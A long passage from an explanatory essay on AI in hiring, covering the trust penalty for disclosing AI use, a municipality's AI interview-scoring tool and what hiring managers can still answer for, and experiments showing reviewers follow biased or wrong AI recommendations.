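In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates for a task, knowing their own pay would depend on how well their choice performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose a daily user. The last experiment, with 1,006 people, varied the task. The penalty disappeared for a digital task that suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users had a slight advantage.

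These last two results matter for recruiters. A manager who uses ChatGPT every day may not mind that a recruiter used it to draft an advert, but might react differently to hearing that software ranked the applicants, if they see judging people as the recruiter's job. The experiments didn't test that distinction, but if it holds, the uses most worth disclosing are also the most awkward to admit.

Assumptions that work done with AI is worse can't fully explain why evaluators rate people who use it lower. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical computer code and varied only the account of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and her coauthors found no such difference by age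 or gender, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one, and found that disclosure did not always reduce trust among its 40 participants. But news readers have no working relationship with the writer, so the result is weak evidence about managers and recruiters.

The workplace experiments have a similar weakness, because in most of them people formed a first impression of a stranger from a few lines of text. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be smaller when the evaluator knows the person, so a manager who has hired a dozen good people through the same recruiter may well not mind that the recruiter used AI. Attitudes may also have shifted as AI has spread. Schilke and Reimann think that part of the penalty comes from AI use seeming unusual, so it could shrink as more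 people use AI openly.

### When silence pays

Disclosing costs trust, but being found out costs more. A recruiter who cares only about her standing with the manager would have to weigh a certain small loss against a possible larger one. Let *D* be the trust she loses by disclosing, *E* the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and *q* the chance of exposure. Silence is the better bet when

*qE* < *D*,

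or, put differently, when *q* is less than *D*/*E*. If exposure costs twice as much as disclosure, she does better by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. If it costs four times as much, the figure is 25%. (The experiments show that *E* is larger than *D*, but these ratios are invented.)

For a shortlist, *q* is probably small. The recruiter with the Crisp summaries said that people rarely opened the transcripts, and a ranking leaves no visible trace on the top CVs. Warning recruiters that concealment could backfire is therefore unlikely to persuade many of them. People also disclose things for other reasons, such as honesty, habit or the example of a colleague they respect.

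Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* found that 94% of US knowledge workers used AI at work and that roughly three in four were vocal about it with their manager and peers. The remaining quarter or so may be an undercount, because employees who hide their use from a manager may not admit it in a survey either. Atlassian also sells workplace software and has an interest in how people see AI.

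Even if the figure is accurate, it probably overstates how much managers know about particular decisions. Employees can be open about using AI in general without mentioning that it wrote a particular document. For example, a recruiter who recommends ChatGPT to her colleagues may still send a manager three AI-drafted recommendations under her own name.

Atlassian also ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 knowledge workers. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical peer for a prominent project if the peer had disclosed AI use, although the work was identical. According to Atlassian, they rated that peer as ten times lazier, but a ratio means little on a scale with no natural zero. The company concluded that how people framed their disclosure mattered, but that saying nothing was safer.

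Research on employees who conceal AI use points to similar motives. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* (2026) found that anxiety about disclosure and fear of seeming less competent were the strongest predictors of concealment in consulting and other professional services. It suggests that people who keep quiet may be worried about how supervisors and clients will interpret AI-supported work, rather than trying to deceive them. *Why Hide AI Use?* (2026) likewise treats fear of negative evaluation as one possible reason for concealment in marketing, where managers and clients judge work that has no single right answer. The consulting results are associations, so they can't establish that fear caused the concealment. Hiding AI use might instead make people more anxious about admitting it.

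### Leaving disclosure to the recruiter

If disclosure is voluntary and a fair number of recruiters don't mention using AI, a manager can infer very little from a recruiter's silence about it. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI shaped 60 of the 100 shortlists that a company's managers receive in a year, and recruiters mention it for half of those 60. AI also shaped 30 of the 70 shortlists that came without a mention, so a manager who assumed that a person had done the work on those 70 would be wrong about 43% of them.

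Voluntary disclosure also penalizes recruiters for being candid. If two recruiters use the same ranking tool in the same way, the one who tells the hiring manager looks lazier than the one who doesn't. Her colleagues can see this and learn to keep quiet about their own use. The manager may also start to double-check her work while trusting other shortlists that need just as much checking.

Making disclosure mandatory would not by itself remove the penalty, since trust fell in the 2025 experiments whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary. Schilke and Reimann argue that a mandatory rule needs robust enforcement, or only those who comply will lose trust. They also suggest that organisations present AI use as a normal part of the role. This might help, but an employer who takes it too far could reassure managers about a ranking they ought to question. The aim should be for managers to keep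 checking the recruiter's summary without thinking less of her.

Enforcement can deal with recruiters who hide AI use, but not with those who don't recognise it. The senior recruiter who felt in control of the bot could tick a box saying "no AI decisions" and believe it. A manager would learn more by asking her what happened at each step: who wrote the criteria, who read the applications that didn't make the list, and who wrote the interview summaries. She could answer these without deciding whether anything counted as AI. But she couldn't report a rubric item she never noticed or a setting someone else chose, so for those the manager would need records that don't depend on her memory or candour.

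## One municipality's recruitment tool: which questions the hiring manager could still answer

A recruitment system can keep records that don't depend on anyone's memory, but these help a hiring manager only if they contain what the manager needs and the manager can see them. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) examined both conditions at a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. They worked out what each person in the hiring process must be able to find out, and whether that person still could once the tool was in place.

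The municipality commissioned the assessment before connecting the tool to its own process. The researchers interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the vendor's representatives for more than ten hours in total and read both organisations' documentation. They then mapped how information moved through the process and the tool, and checked the maps with the interviewees. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that worked on the assessment. The firm was paid for that work, but not for the academic research.

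### The existing process and the tool

For senior posts, the municipality starts with a requirement profile, which lists the competencies the job needs. Applicants send in a CV. The recruiter and the hiring manager score the applicants separately on a four-grade scale, then meet to choose a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates take a personality test from an outside company and have an interview about their competencies. The recruiter checks references and credentials, and the hiring manager makes the final choice based on the recruiter's recommendation.

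This manager graded the applicants before anyone drew up a shortlist, and so knows much more about them than the payroll manager did. The weakness of the process was that nobody had to document the reasons for a grade, and nobody formally recorded why the meeting chose some candidates over others.

The AI tool interviews applicants by chat. The vendor and the employer first turn the requirement profile into a template, which sets the questions, how each is scored and how much each score counts. Software removes applicants who fail the hard requirements, and the rest answer the questions. The chat program only collects the answers. Separate software scores them, using fixed rules for some questions and language models for others, and combines the scores into a total. The scoring does not use the CV. The recruiter receives a ranked list with scores and can open any candidate's record to read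 each question, answer and score.

The vendor accepts that the tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act but, like Workday, maintains that it only supports recruiters and doesn't make hiring decisions. However, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) point out in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, a companion paper on the same project, that recruiters could not edit the scores, so accepting the ranking took far less work than departing from it. They expected this to encourage automation bias.

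### Transparent to whom?

Brännström and colleagues treat transparency as a relation between a system and a role, though people often describe it as a fixed property of the system. People in each role need certain information to carry out their duties. A rejected applicant may need to know at which step they were eliminated, while an HR manager needs to know whether everyone went through the same procedure. The researchers call these a role's legitimate questions. A system is transparent to a role when the people in that role can answer all of their legitimate questions from what they can access.

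The same tool can therefore be transparent to a recruiter but not to a hiring manager. Publishing more documentation may not help if it describes the tool in general and the manager is asking about one finalist.

In the paper's notation (with subscripts left out), a role is a triple,

R = ⟨Q, S, V⟩.

Q is the set of legitimate questions. S is structural knowledge, what people in the role know about how the process works, for example from manuals or training. V is operational access, what they can read about actual cases, such as a candidate's answers, a score or a log entry. The researchers compare S to a manual in a drawer and V to a wall of live gauges. An operator needs the manual to interpret the gauges but can't learn the current readings from it.

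The researchers take their definition of "settle" from inquisitive semantics, a branch of logic that represents a question by the information that would resolve it. Information settles a question when it leaves only one possible answer. For example, the tool's description rules out any use of the CV in scoring, so anyone who knows how the tool works can settle whether a CV affected a score from S alone. But S can't settle whether software scored a particular finalist, because the tool allows both automatic and manual scoring. The manager would need a record about that finalist, which would be part of V.

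A question *q* about how the process works is answerable for a role when

mdn(S) ⊆ L(*q*).

For a question about a particular case, V replaces S. L(*q*) stands for the states of information that settle *q*. The "maximal descriptive network", mdn(S), is the most detailed account of the process that someone can build from S without guessing at the parts they can't see.

This makes the test strict. Suppose a manager can see six sub-scores that appear to produce a candidate's total, but a hidden step also affects it. Under this definition, the sub-scores don't explain the total, even if the manager thinks they do, because the hidden step could have overridden all of them.

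### Three ways to install the same tool

Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the tool into the process for senior posts.

With *intake only*, the tool takes in applications and removes people who fail the hard requirements. The recruiter and the hiring manager score everyone else, as before.

With *AI scoring*, the tool also replaces the first round of human scoring. All the remaining candidates still go to the selection meeting, but the recruiter and manager arrive with the tool's ranking instead of their own grades. Because they haven't formed opinions by grading the candidates, they will probably start from the ranking. They can accept it without effort, but to overrule it they have to read the candidates' answers.

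With an *automatic cut-off*, there is no selection meeting. Candidates above a threshold go on to the personality test and interview, and the software rejects everyone below it.

In an invented example, 200 people apply for a senior post. Under each installation, 50 fail the hard requirements and 15 reach the shortlist. The other 135 met the requirements but were not shortlisted. How many of those 135 did a person consider?

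With intake only, the answer is all 135, because the recruiter and the manager graded each of them.

With AI scoring, the participants at the meeting could consider any number of the 135 candidates they don't shortlist, from none to all. Everyone is on the list, but the participants may not read far down it. If reading one candidate's answers takes five minutes, reading all 150 candidates' answers would take 12.5 hours. If the participants read only the top 30 and shortlisted 15 of them, they would need two and a half hours and would consider only 15 of the 135 candidates not shortlisted.

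With the automatic cut-off, nobody at the municipality considers any of the 135. The researchers also state that no human assessor sees the candidates below the threshold. That doesn't quite fit their own description of the tool, which sent some candidates' answers to outside assessors for scoring. If one candidate in ten went this way, outside assessors would have scored about 14 of the 135, but they would have had no say in where the threshold fell.

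Software removes the other 50 applicants under every installation, so a needless requirement like the payroll certificate would do harm even with intake only.

All three installations could produce the same 15 names. A manager filling a senior post would at least know whether they had graded the applicants themselves. But the municipality also recruits in large numbers for operational jobs, and Brännström and colleagues describe the manager as taking part in that process only at the beginning and the end. A manager who received 15 names this way couldn't tell from the list whether anyone had considered the other 135 applicants.

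### The hiring manager's five questions

Brännström and colleagues listed five questions for the hiring manager and rated each as answerable, partially answerable or blocked, both before the tool arrived and under each installation. The table below shows answerable as "yes" and partially answerable as "partly". Its last column covers only candidates above the cut-off.

| Hiring manager's question | Before the tool | Intake only | AI scoring | Automatic cut-off |
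|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this candidate meet the job requirements? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which candidate should I select? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Can I justify this candidate over the others? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| What was the basis of the final selection decision? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Can I take responsibility for this decision, given how it was reached? | Yes | Yes | Process: yes; this case: partly | Process: partly; this case: unclear |

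Using the tool only for intake leaves all five answers unchanged. With AI scoring, the manager can still judge whether a finalist meets the requirements but is less able to choose between candidates or justify the choice. The researchers don't explain each rating separately. A likely reason is that the manager can judge one finalist from the interview and test results, but has to rely on a ranking they had no part in to compare candidates.

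The question of what the final decision was based on was only partly answerable from the start, because the municipality kept few records of its meetings. The researchers checked this question against the logs, so what the manager remembered didn't count.

The question about responsibility combines several others, so its rating is as low as that of the least answerable one. It covers both how the process works and what happened in the case at hand. Before the tool was introduced, and when it handled only intake, the manager could answer both parts. With AI scoring, the manager still knows how the process works but can only partly establish what happened to these candidates.

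With the automatic cut-off, the manager can only partly answer even the part about the process. For the part about the case, the paper's table shows "E", which also appears in the recruiter's question about equal treatment but isn't in the legend. It is probably a misprint for "B", meaning blocked. Whichever letter is correct, the manager can't fully answer the question, because the answer about the process is only partial.

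For candidates below the cut-off, the first four questions don't apply, but the question about responsibility does. The researchers rated both parts of it as blocked. In the invented example, the manager would approve a process that rejected 135 of the 150 qualified applicants, without being able to tell whether they could answer for those rejections.

The ratings depend heavily on which questions are on the list. None of the hiring manager's first four questions is about whether the process rejected someone better than the finalists. If the researchers had included that question, AI scoring would probably have looked worse too, since the people at the meeting might never read most of the answers. The framework can't be used to decide which questions belong on the list. The researchers based theirs on the professional duties that staff described in interviews, which they used in place of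 a full legal analysis.

They also seem a little generous to the old process in judging that the manager could take responsibility for its decisions even though nobody had recorded the reasons for the shortlist. That may be true on the day of the decision, when the manager remembers the meeting. But accountability in Bovens's sense can involve questions from a court or a director a year later, when the manager may have only a few grades and personal notes to rely on.

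AI scoring would improve some of the records. The HR manager's question about how a decision was reached went from blocked to partially answerable, presumably because the tool stored answers and scores where people had kept few notes. The organisation could therefore have better records of a decision that the manager understood less well.

### When a person gave the score

The software scored most candidates automatically. For a minority, human assessors scored the answers to the competence questions instead, which the researchers call the human fallback. The vendor outsourced this work. No candidate received both kinds of score. The documentation explained when the fallback applied. The tool recorded which candidates had gone through it, but didn't show this on the recruiter's screen or in the ranked list.

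Without a record of where each score and summary came from, anyone reading the list would assume that software had produced every score. The payroll manager could also make the opposite mistake and take a machine-written summary for the recruiter's own work.

The software scored each answer separately, after a translation step that removed some differences in grammar and spelling. Brännström and colleagues argue that this limited the scope for bias against particular groups, and the vendor's own tests found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most-used scoring models. Human assessors, by contrast, read the whole interview, and could pick up more clues about a candidate's background and let one answer influence their view of the next. The vendor's tests did not fully cover human scoring, so a manager who relied on them could have been wrongly reassured about the candidates whom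 people scored.

Brännström and colleagues give a hypothetical appeal that shows why it matters whether software or a person scored an interview. A rejected candidate gave hostile answers to two questions and scored zero on both. Their next 16 answers showed high competence but also received low scores. If software scored each answer separately, the hostility should not have affected the later scores, so something may be wrong with the scoring models. If a person scored the interview, the earlier hostility might have biased them against the later answers. The official handling the appeal can see the pattern but can't tell which explanation to investigate.

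Applicants had the wrong impression too. They had been told that AI would evaluate them, which was untrue for those who went through the fallback. Telling the hiring manager that "AI scored the applicants" would have repeated the error. An accurate disclosure would have had to show for each candidate whether software or a person gave the score.

After the assessment, the vendor had to disclose which candidates had gone through the fallback, and the municipality began to log informal decisions. In follow-up interviews three months later, Brännström and colleagues heard that the municipality had also added formal checkpoints to its hiring process. They don't report whether hiring decisions improved.

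Labelling the human scores would probably not have restored the hiring manager's answers, however. Brännström and colleagues marked the ratings in their table that would have been higher without the fallback, and none of the hiring manager's ratings is marked. The manager's difficulties under AI scoring must therefore have had other causes. One is probably that the manager no longer did the grading. The researchers also point to missing features, such as a way to search the answers or change an assessment, which they considered almost as damaging as the undisclosed fallback and the missing records.

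Keeping human assessment alongside the AI scores might restore a basis for comparison. In the companion paper, Brännström and colleagues considered this for the municipality's high-volume hiring, where recruiters would see the tool's scores and their own assessments of video interviews. But the proposed process had no rule for resolving disagreements between the two, and the researchers expected the AI score to influence the recruiters' judgement.

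### Having the information and understanding it

Brännström and colleagues used a model of the process to reason about what each role could find out if the municipality installed the tool. They did not watch a manager try to answer the five questions. The case involved one municipality and one vendor, both cooperative and committed to complying with the law. A less willing vendor might have revealed less about its tool. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and "partially answerable" could cover anything from a small gap to a serious one.

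If software rejects everyone below a cut-off and sends only the others forward, its design is enough to show that the manager can't have considered the rejected candidates. It is less certain whether managers using AI scoring would defer to the ranking, and that has to be tested with people.

The framework deliberately leaves out whether people understand the information they can access. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, the same researchers' earlier study of a recruitment firm, suggests that this omission is substantial. The recruiters saw the firm's matching tool mainly as a search tool, while its developers saw it mainly as a ranking tool. The recruiters also didn't know that the tool discarded the job description they had entered whenever the client had supplied one. Because it showed them a ranking without scores, they couldn't see when two candidates were almost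 tied. A hiring manager who never uses such a tool could easily misunderstand it in the same ways.

Knowing more about AI may not prevent this. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) examined how HR managers interpreted a system that recommends job candidates, and whether adding explanations helped. Managers with higher AI literacy had a lower objective understanding of the interfaces. This is only an association, but it is reason to check whether managers understand a disclosure rather than assume that the technically confident ones do.

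Under the automatic cut-off, understanding alone would not be enough. The process has no step at which a manager could bring back an excellent candidate discovered among the 135, so the municipality would have to add one.

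## Experiments on reviewers who know that advice comes from AI

Brännström and colleagues expected people at the municipality to start from the software's ranking, but they didn't test this. Other researchers have given people advice about job applicants, told them it came from AI, and recorded whom they chose. Participants followed biased or wrong advice despite knowing its source.

### Choosing candidates with a biased AI

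In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to pick candidates for interview with the help of AI recommendations that the researchers had deliberately biased by race.

In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Each participant compared white candidates with only one of these three groups. All four were men with similar qualifications. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. Names and memberships of student or cultural societies signalled race. Eight of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status, such as housekeeper.

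The researchers told all participants that they had developed new AI tools to help with hiring, and that a green tick meant the AI recommended a candidate and a red cross meant it didn't. They did not mention that the tools might favour one race.

Each participant completed four scenarios, the first without AI advice. The other three offered neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. The neutral AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate, while the severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers simulated these recommendations. To set the moderate bias, they had three language models rank CVs for the same 16 jobs. For high-status jobs, for example, the simulated AI favoured white over Black candidates 83.5% of the time. Other participants saw the same bias in reverse.

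Nobody in the final data picked the unqualified candidate, so every decision favoured one group by two to one. The table shows the estimated share of decisions in which participants picked two white candidates and one non-white candidate.

| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
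| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the advice was neutral or moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rates. They departed a little from severely biased advice but still followed it most of the time. Of the 16 comparisons between biased advice and either neutral advice or no advice, 13 were statistically significant.

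The study's best-known result, that people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time, comes from decisions about high-status jobs made with a severely biased AI. The preferred group's share of interviews was smaller, because even a participant who accepted every recommendation had to give the third place to someone the AI had rejected. If *p* is the share of decisions with two white candidates, participants picked 1 + *p* white candidates on average, so each white candidate had a (1 + *p*)/2 chance of an interview and each non-white candidate had a (2 − *p*)/2 chance. Without AI, both chances were about 75%. When a severely biased AI favoured white candidates for a high-status job, a white candidate's chance rose to 95% and an equally qualified non-white candidate's fell to 55%.

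A low opinion of the AI gave participants limited protection from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations poor, severe bias in favour of non-white candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the chance that they chose mostly white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Participants who said the advice was unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington. Zhao and Wei recommend that experiments check for such uneven deference, since a reviewer may resist the AI for some groups of applicants but defer to it for others.

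Wilson and her coauthors also tested whether an implicit association test (IAT) would help reduce bias. The test measures how quickly people sort faces or names together with words such as "competent" and "unskilled", and some employers use it in bias training. Participants took it before the hiring task in half of the conditions and after it in the other half. The University of Washington reported that bias dropped 13% when people took the test first, which overstates the result. For high-status jobs, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher in that group, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The pattern also covered the scenarios without AI, so it doesn't show that the test made people more resistant to AI advice in particular.

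The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and were not professional recruiters. Many had a little experience of hiring or managing staff. An exploratory analysis found no sign that this experience changed their choices, but professional recruiters might still choose differently.

A more serious limitation is that the candidates were equally good. Someone who can't separate four strong CVs may use the AI's ticks to break the tie without trusting them much, and the employer still gets an equally good candidate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a person in the process may pass on an AI's bias, but it can't show whether people would choose a worse candidate because the AI favoured them. It also had no group that saw the same ticks and crosses without knowing they came from AI, so it didn't measure the effect of disclosure itself. The results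 do show that knowing about the AI isn't enough to make managers correct its bias.

### Advice from an expert or from an algorithm

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) compared AI advice with human advice on candidates of unequal quality. Its 694 participants were French professionals who helped select staff for their employers, about half of them for at least three years.

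Each participant read an advert for an HR manager and two short CVs, one that fitted the job and one that was clearly less suitable. Some received no advice. Others read a recommendation from the head of a recruitment agency that the company had used before, or from an algorithm by a fictional start-up called HR Predict. Half of the recommendations favoured the wrong CV.

Participants said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale, even when the advice was wrong. But wrong advice from the algorithm changed their choices more. Without advice, 35.8% ranked the unsuitable CV first. Wrong advice from the human expert raised this to 40% and had no significant effect on the scores participants gave the two CVs. Wrong advice from the algorithm raised it to 55.4%.

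Correct advice from either source did not significantly widen the gap between participants' scores for the two CVs, compared with the group that received no advice. The algorithm's incorrect advice, however, did clear harm in this experiment.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the two kinds of advice were also presented differently. The expert's advice came as excerpts from phone conversations, while the algorithm ranked applicants by how closely they matched the job. A match rate may seem more precise than a remark made by phone, whatever its source. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux also suggest that some participants may have assumed the adviser had noticed something they had missed, which is not unreasonable when someone else has studied the CV.

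Experience didn't protect people from bad advice here either. In an exploratory analysis, recruiters with more expertise were more likely to choose the unsuitable CV on the algorithm's advice, and conscientious ones were less likely. The most important predictor was how participants rated their own judgement against the algorithm's. Those who thought theirs was better were more likely to follow its mistaken advice.

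An employer therefore can't rely on a manager's scepticism. A hiring manager may sincerely say they don't trust the ranking software and still interview the people it put at the top. Surveys of attitudes can't detect this. *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* (Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, 2025) examines how a comparison with recruiters affects an algorithm's perceived trustworthiness. The French experiment suggests it would be risky to infer from perceived trustworthiness how often people take the advice.

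### When people ignore good advice

Some employers may instead worry that a manager who is told AI shaped a shortlist will discard it even if it is good. Researchers call reluctance to use an algorithm's advice "algorithm aversion." *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on workers who classified images with AI help, tried to prevent it. Earlier research had found that people may overreact to a single bad recommendation, so the researchers told workers in advance that the AI was right 85% of the time and could miss images that looked easy.

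Discarding good advice in hiring makes shortlists worse. In *Better Together*, recruiters who received AI interview reports shortlisted candidates who were more likely to pass a blind final interview. The reports may be especially useful for junior technical jobs, where CVs contain little useful information. It is unclear whether a payroll manager would benefit as much from them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure mistakes in relying on AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires someone to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, so trusting all AI advice a bit less doesn't achieve it.

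Suppose a manager must choose between two finalists for each of 100 vacancies. In each pair, one finalist is better, and the AI recommends that one 80 times.

- A manager who always follows the AI chooses correctly 80 times.
- A manager who distrusts the AI and overrides 30% of its recommendations at random keeps 56 of the 80 correct ones and fixes 6 of the 20 mistakes. That makes 62 correct choices.
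- A manager who overrides half of the AI's mistakes and only 5% of its correct recommendations keeps 76 and fixes 10, for a total of 86.

The manager who scored 86 overrode the AI only 14 times, compared with 30 for the one who scored 62.

More generally, let *s* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *w* the share of its wrong recommendations that the manager overrides, and *r* the share of its right ones. The manager's share of correct choices is

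*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*w*.

This beats always following the AI only when

*w*/*r* > *s*/(1 − *s*).

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a manager must be more than four times as likely to override a mistake as a correct recommendation to improve on its accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, the manager must be more than 19 times as likely. Reviewers therefore find it harder to improve on more accurate tools. Improving on a real shortlist is harder still, because a manager who correctly rejects the AI's choice may well pick another wrong person from a long list.

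Disclosure helps only if it makes the manager better at choosing which advice to override. Saying that AI was used may make a manager suspicious, but it doesn't show where the mistakes are, so the result could be closer to 62 than to 86. An accuracy figure has the same weakness, since a manager who knows that the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100 still can't tell which 20 are wrong. It's also unclear how people would use the figure. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people give more weight to human advisers they know to be accurate, but that the same may not hold for algorithms, particularly when the decision-maker has to answer to others.

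Telling reviewers which errors are likely would be more useful. If a recruiter tells the manager that the parser often misreads career breaks, the manager can recheck the dates for applicants who took one and leave the other scores alone.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Hiring managers might be more careful than participants in online experiments, because managers have to answer for the result and participants usually don't. Most of the evidence on whether accountability has this effect comes from flight simulations and similar tasks, where researchers began studying automation bias decades before employers used language models.

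*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, reports that people often followed a faulty aid even when they had a better source in front of them. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned those with the aid that it could be wrong but said that their gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

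The students did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Overall, they did better with the aid, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. As in the example of the 100 vacancies, the aid could improve the total while people still accepted most of its mistakes.

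In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors from automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A hiring manager who expects questions mainly about how quickly they filled the vacancy has less reason to check the AI's advice.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, an experiment with 52 students, supports the same conclusion. The students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability removed this difference.

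Professionals may respond differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots with airline-style cockpit automation and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. But in a post hoc analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made those pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

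Trained pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's extra demand for accountability may add very little, and the same may be true of a hiring manager who has approved shortlists for years. In her thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins doubts whether older findings apply to today's technology. That doubt is reasonable, because a pilot can glance at an instrument that is always right, while the payroll manager would need to read a transcript or reopen rejected applications and would still have to use judgement.

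Accountability can also push people towards the advice. Aghazadeh and colleagues note that it often makes people put in more effort and decide better, but that they sometimes decide worse because they try to anticipate what someone else wants. If the payroll manager's director chose the ranking software and is proud of it, the safest choice for the manager's career may be the candidate at the top of the list.

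### Explanations that feel helpful

*Explained, yet misunderstood* tested whether explaining a ranking helps managers spot bad advice. The study involved 410 HR managers in Germany and used a dashboard modelled on a real recruitment product. The product's advertising showed a candidate ranked first with an A grade, despite a much lower skill match than the people below, and gave no reason. Most of the vendors' AI dashboards that the researchers reviewed didn't state that the results came from AI.

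Every manager first assessed the dashboard without an explanation, then with one of three types of explanation. "Important features" listed what had influenced the result. "What if?" described what would have to change for the AI to reach a different result. "Ranking criteria" summarised the criteria the model applied in general. Managers rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful each version seemed. They also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five factual statements, such as "The data foundation is known".

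All three additions raised the dashboard's average rating on a five-point scale, from 3.10 to 3.31 for important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 for "What if?" and from 2.85 to 3.11 for ranking criteria. The gains were clear only among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as moderate or high.

Understanding mostly did not improve. With ranking criteria, average scores out of five fell in every group: from 2.73 to 2.17 among managers with low AI literacy, 2.68 to 2.20 among those with medium literacy and 2.48 to 2.04 among those with high literacy. "What if?" explanations lowered scores in the low-literacy group and made no significant difference in the others. Random guessing among the three answers would average 1.67, so managers who had just read the AI's criteria did only a little better than chance.

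The exception was important features, which raised the high-literacy group's score from 1.98 to 3.35. That group had started unusually low, which surprised the researchers, so some of the improvement may be a return to a more typical score. Tiredness or practice could also account for part of the changes, since everyone saw the plain dashboard first and no group saw it twice.

The managers were reading a dashboard rather than choosing whom to hire, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations led to worse decisions. But it suggests that an employer shouldn't judge a disclosure by asking managers whether they found it helpful, because they may say yes and still believe that the dashboard contains information it doesn't.

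Zhao and Wei warn that an interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. They propose testing an AI prediction with no reasons against one whose reasons link to evidence. In the payroll example, the claim "has moved a company to a new payroll system" could link to the finalist's words in the transcript, so the manager could check it in a minute. The manager couldn't check the claim from a general list of criteria, even if they understood the list well.

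### Judging before seeing the ranking

Managers could also form their own opinion before they see the AI's advice. Under the municipality's old process, the hiring manager did this by grading applicants before the selection meeting. Medical experiments suggest that people who make an early judgement are less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether good or bad, though it still influences them.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their own estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample after seeing an AI's estimate. The usual measure of this is the weight of advice:

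weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

An expert who first estimates 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.51, so experts moved about halfway to the AI's estimate. They did so whether it made their own estimate better or worse, and they seemed to move further under time pressure. These figures can't show how much more closely the experts would have followed the AI if they hadn't made their own estimates first.

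*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gives a rougher idea of that difference. Participants made treatment decisions, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, in simulated medical emergencies, and could answer before or after a recommendation appeared. In 31 cases, a participant had already answered correctly when an incorrect recommendation appeared. Participants kept 29 of those answers and changed two. In another 12 cases, the participant answered only after the incorrect recommendation appeared, and six of those answers were wrong.

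People who waited may have been less confident or faced a harder decision, so timing alone may not explain the gap. Answering early also made people reluctant to accept good advice. When a correct recommendation followed a wrong answer, participants corrected themselves in 15 cases and kept the wrong answer in 51.

Judging first could therefore raise or lower the number of correct choices a manager makes between finalists. It would help most when the tool is often wrong or the manager is good at the task. When the tool is very accurate and the manager is unreliable, it could lead the manager to reject good advice more often than it prevents bad decisions.

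A written first judgement also helps show how AI advice affects a decision. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers made an initial choice before seeing the AI's recommendation so that the researchers could identify its effect on their final choice. Without the initial choice, nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with the AI reached the same view independently. An employer could test its managers' reliance on AI by recording their choices before and after they see the ranking. If they nearly always switch to the AI's candidate, their approval adds little to the AI's recommendation.

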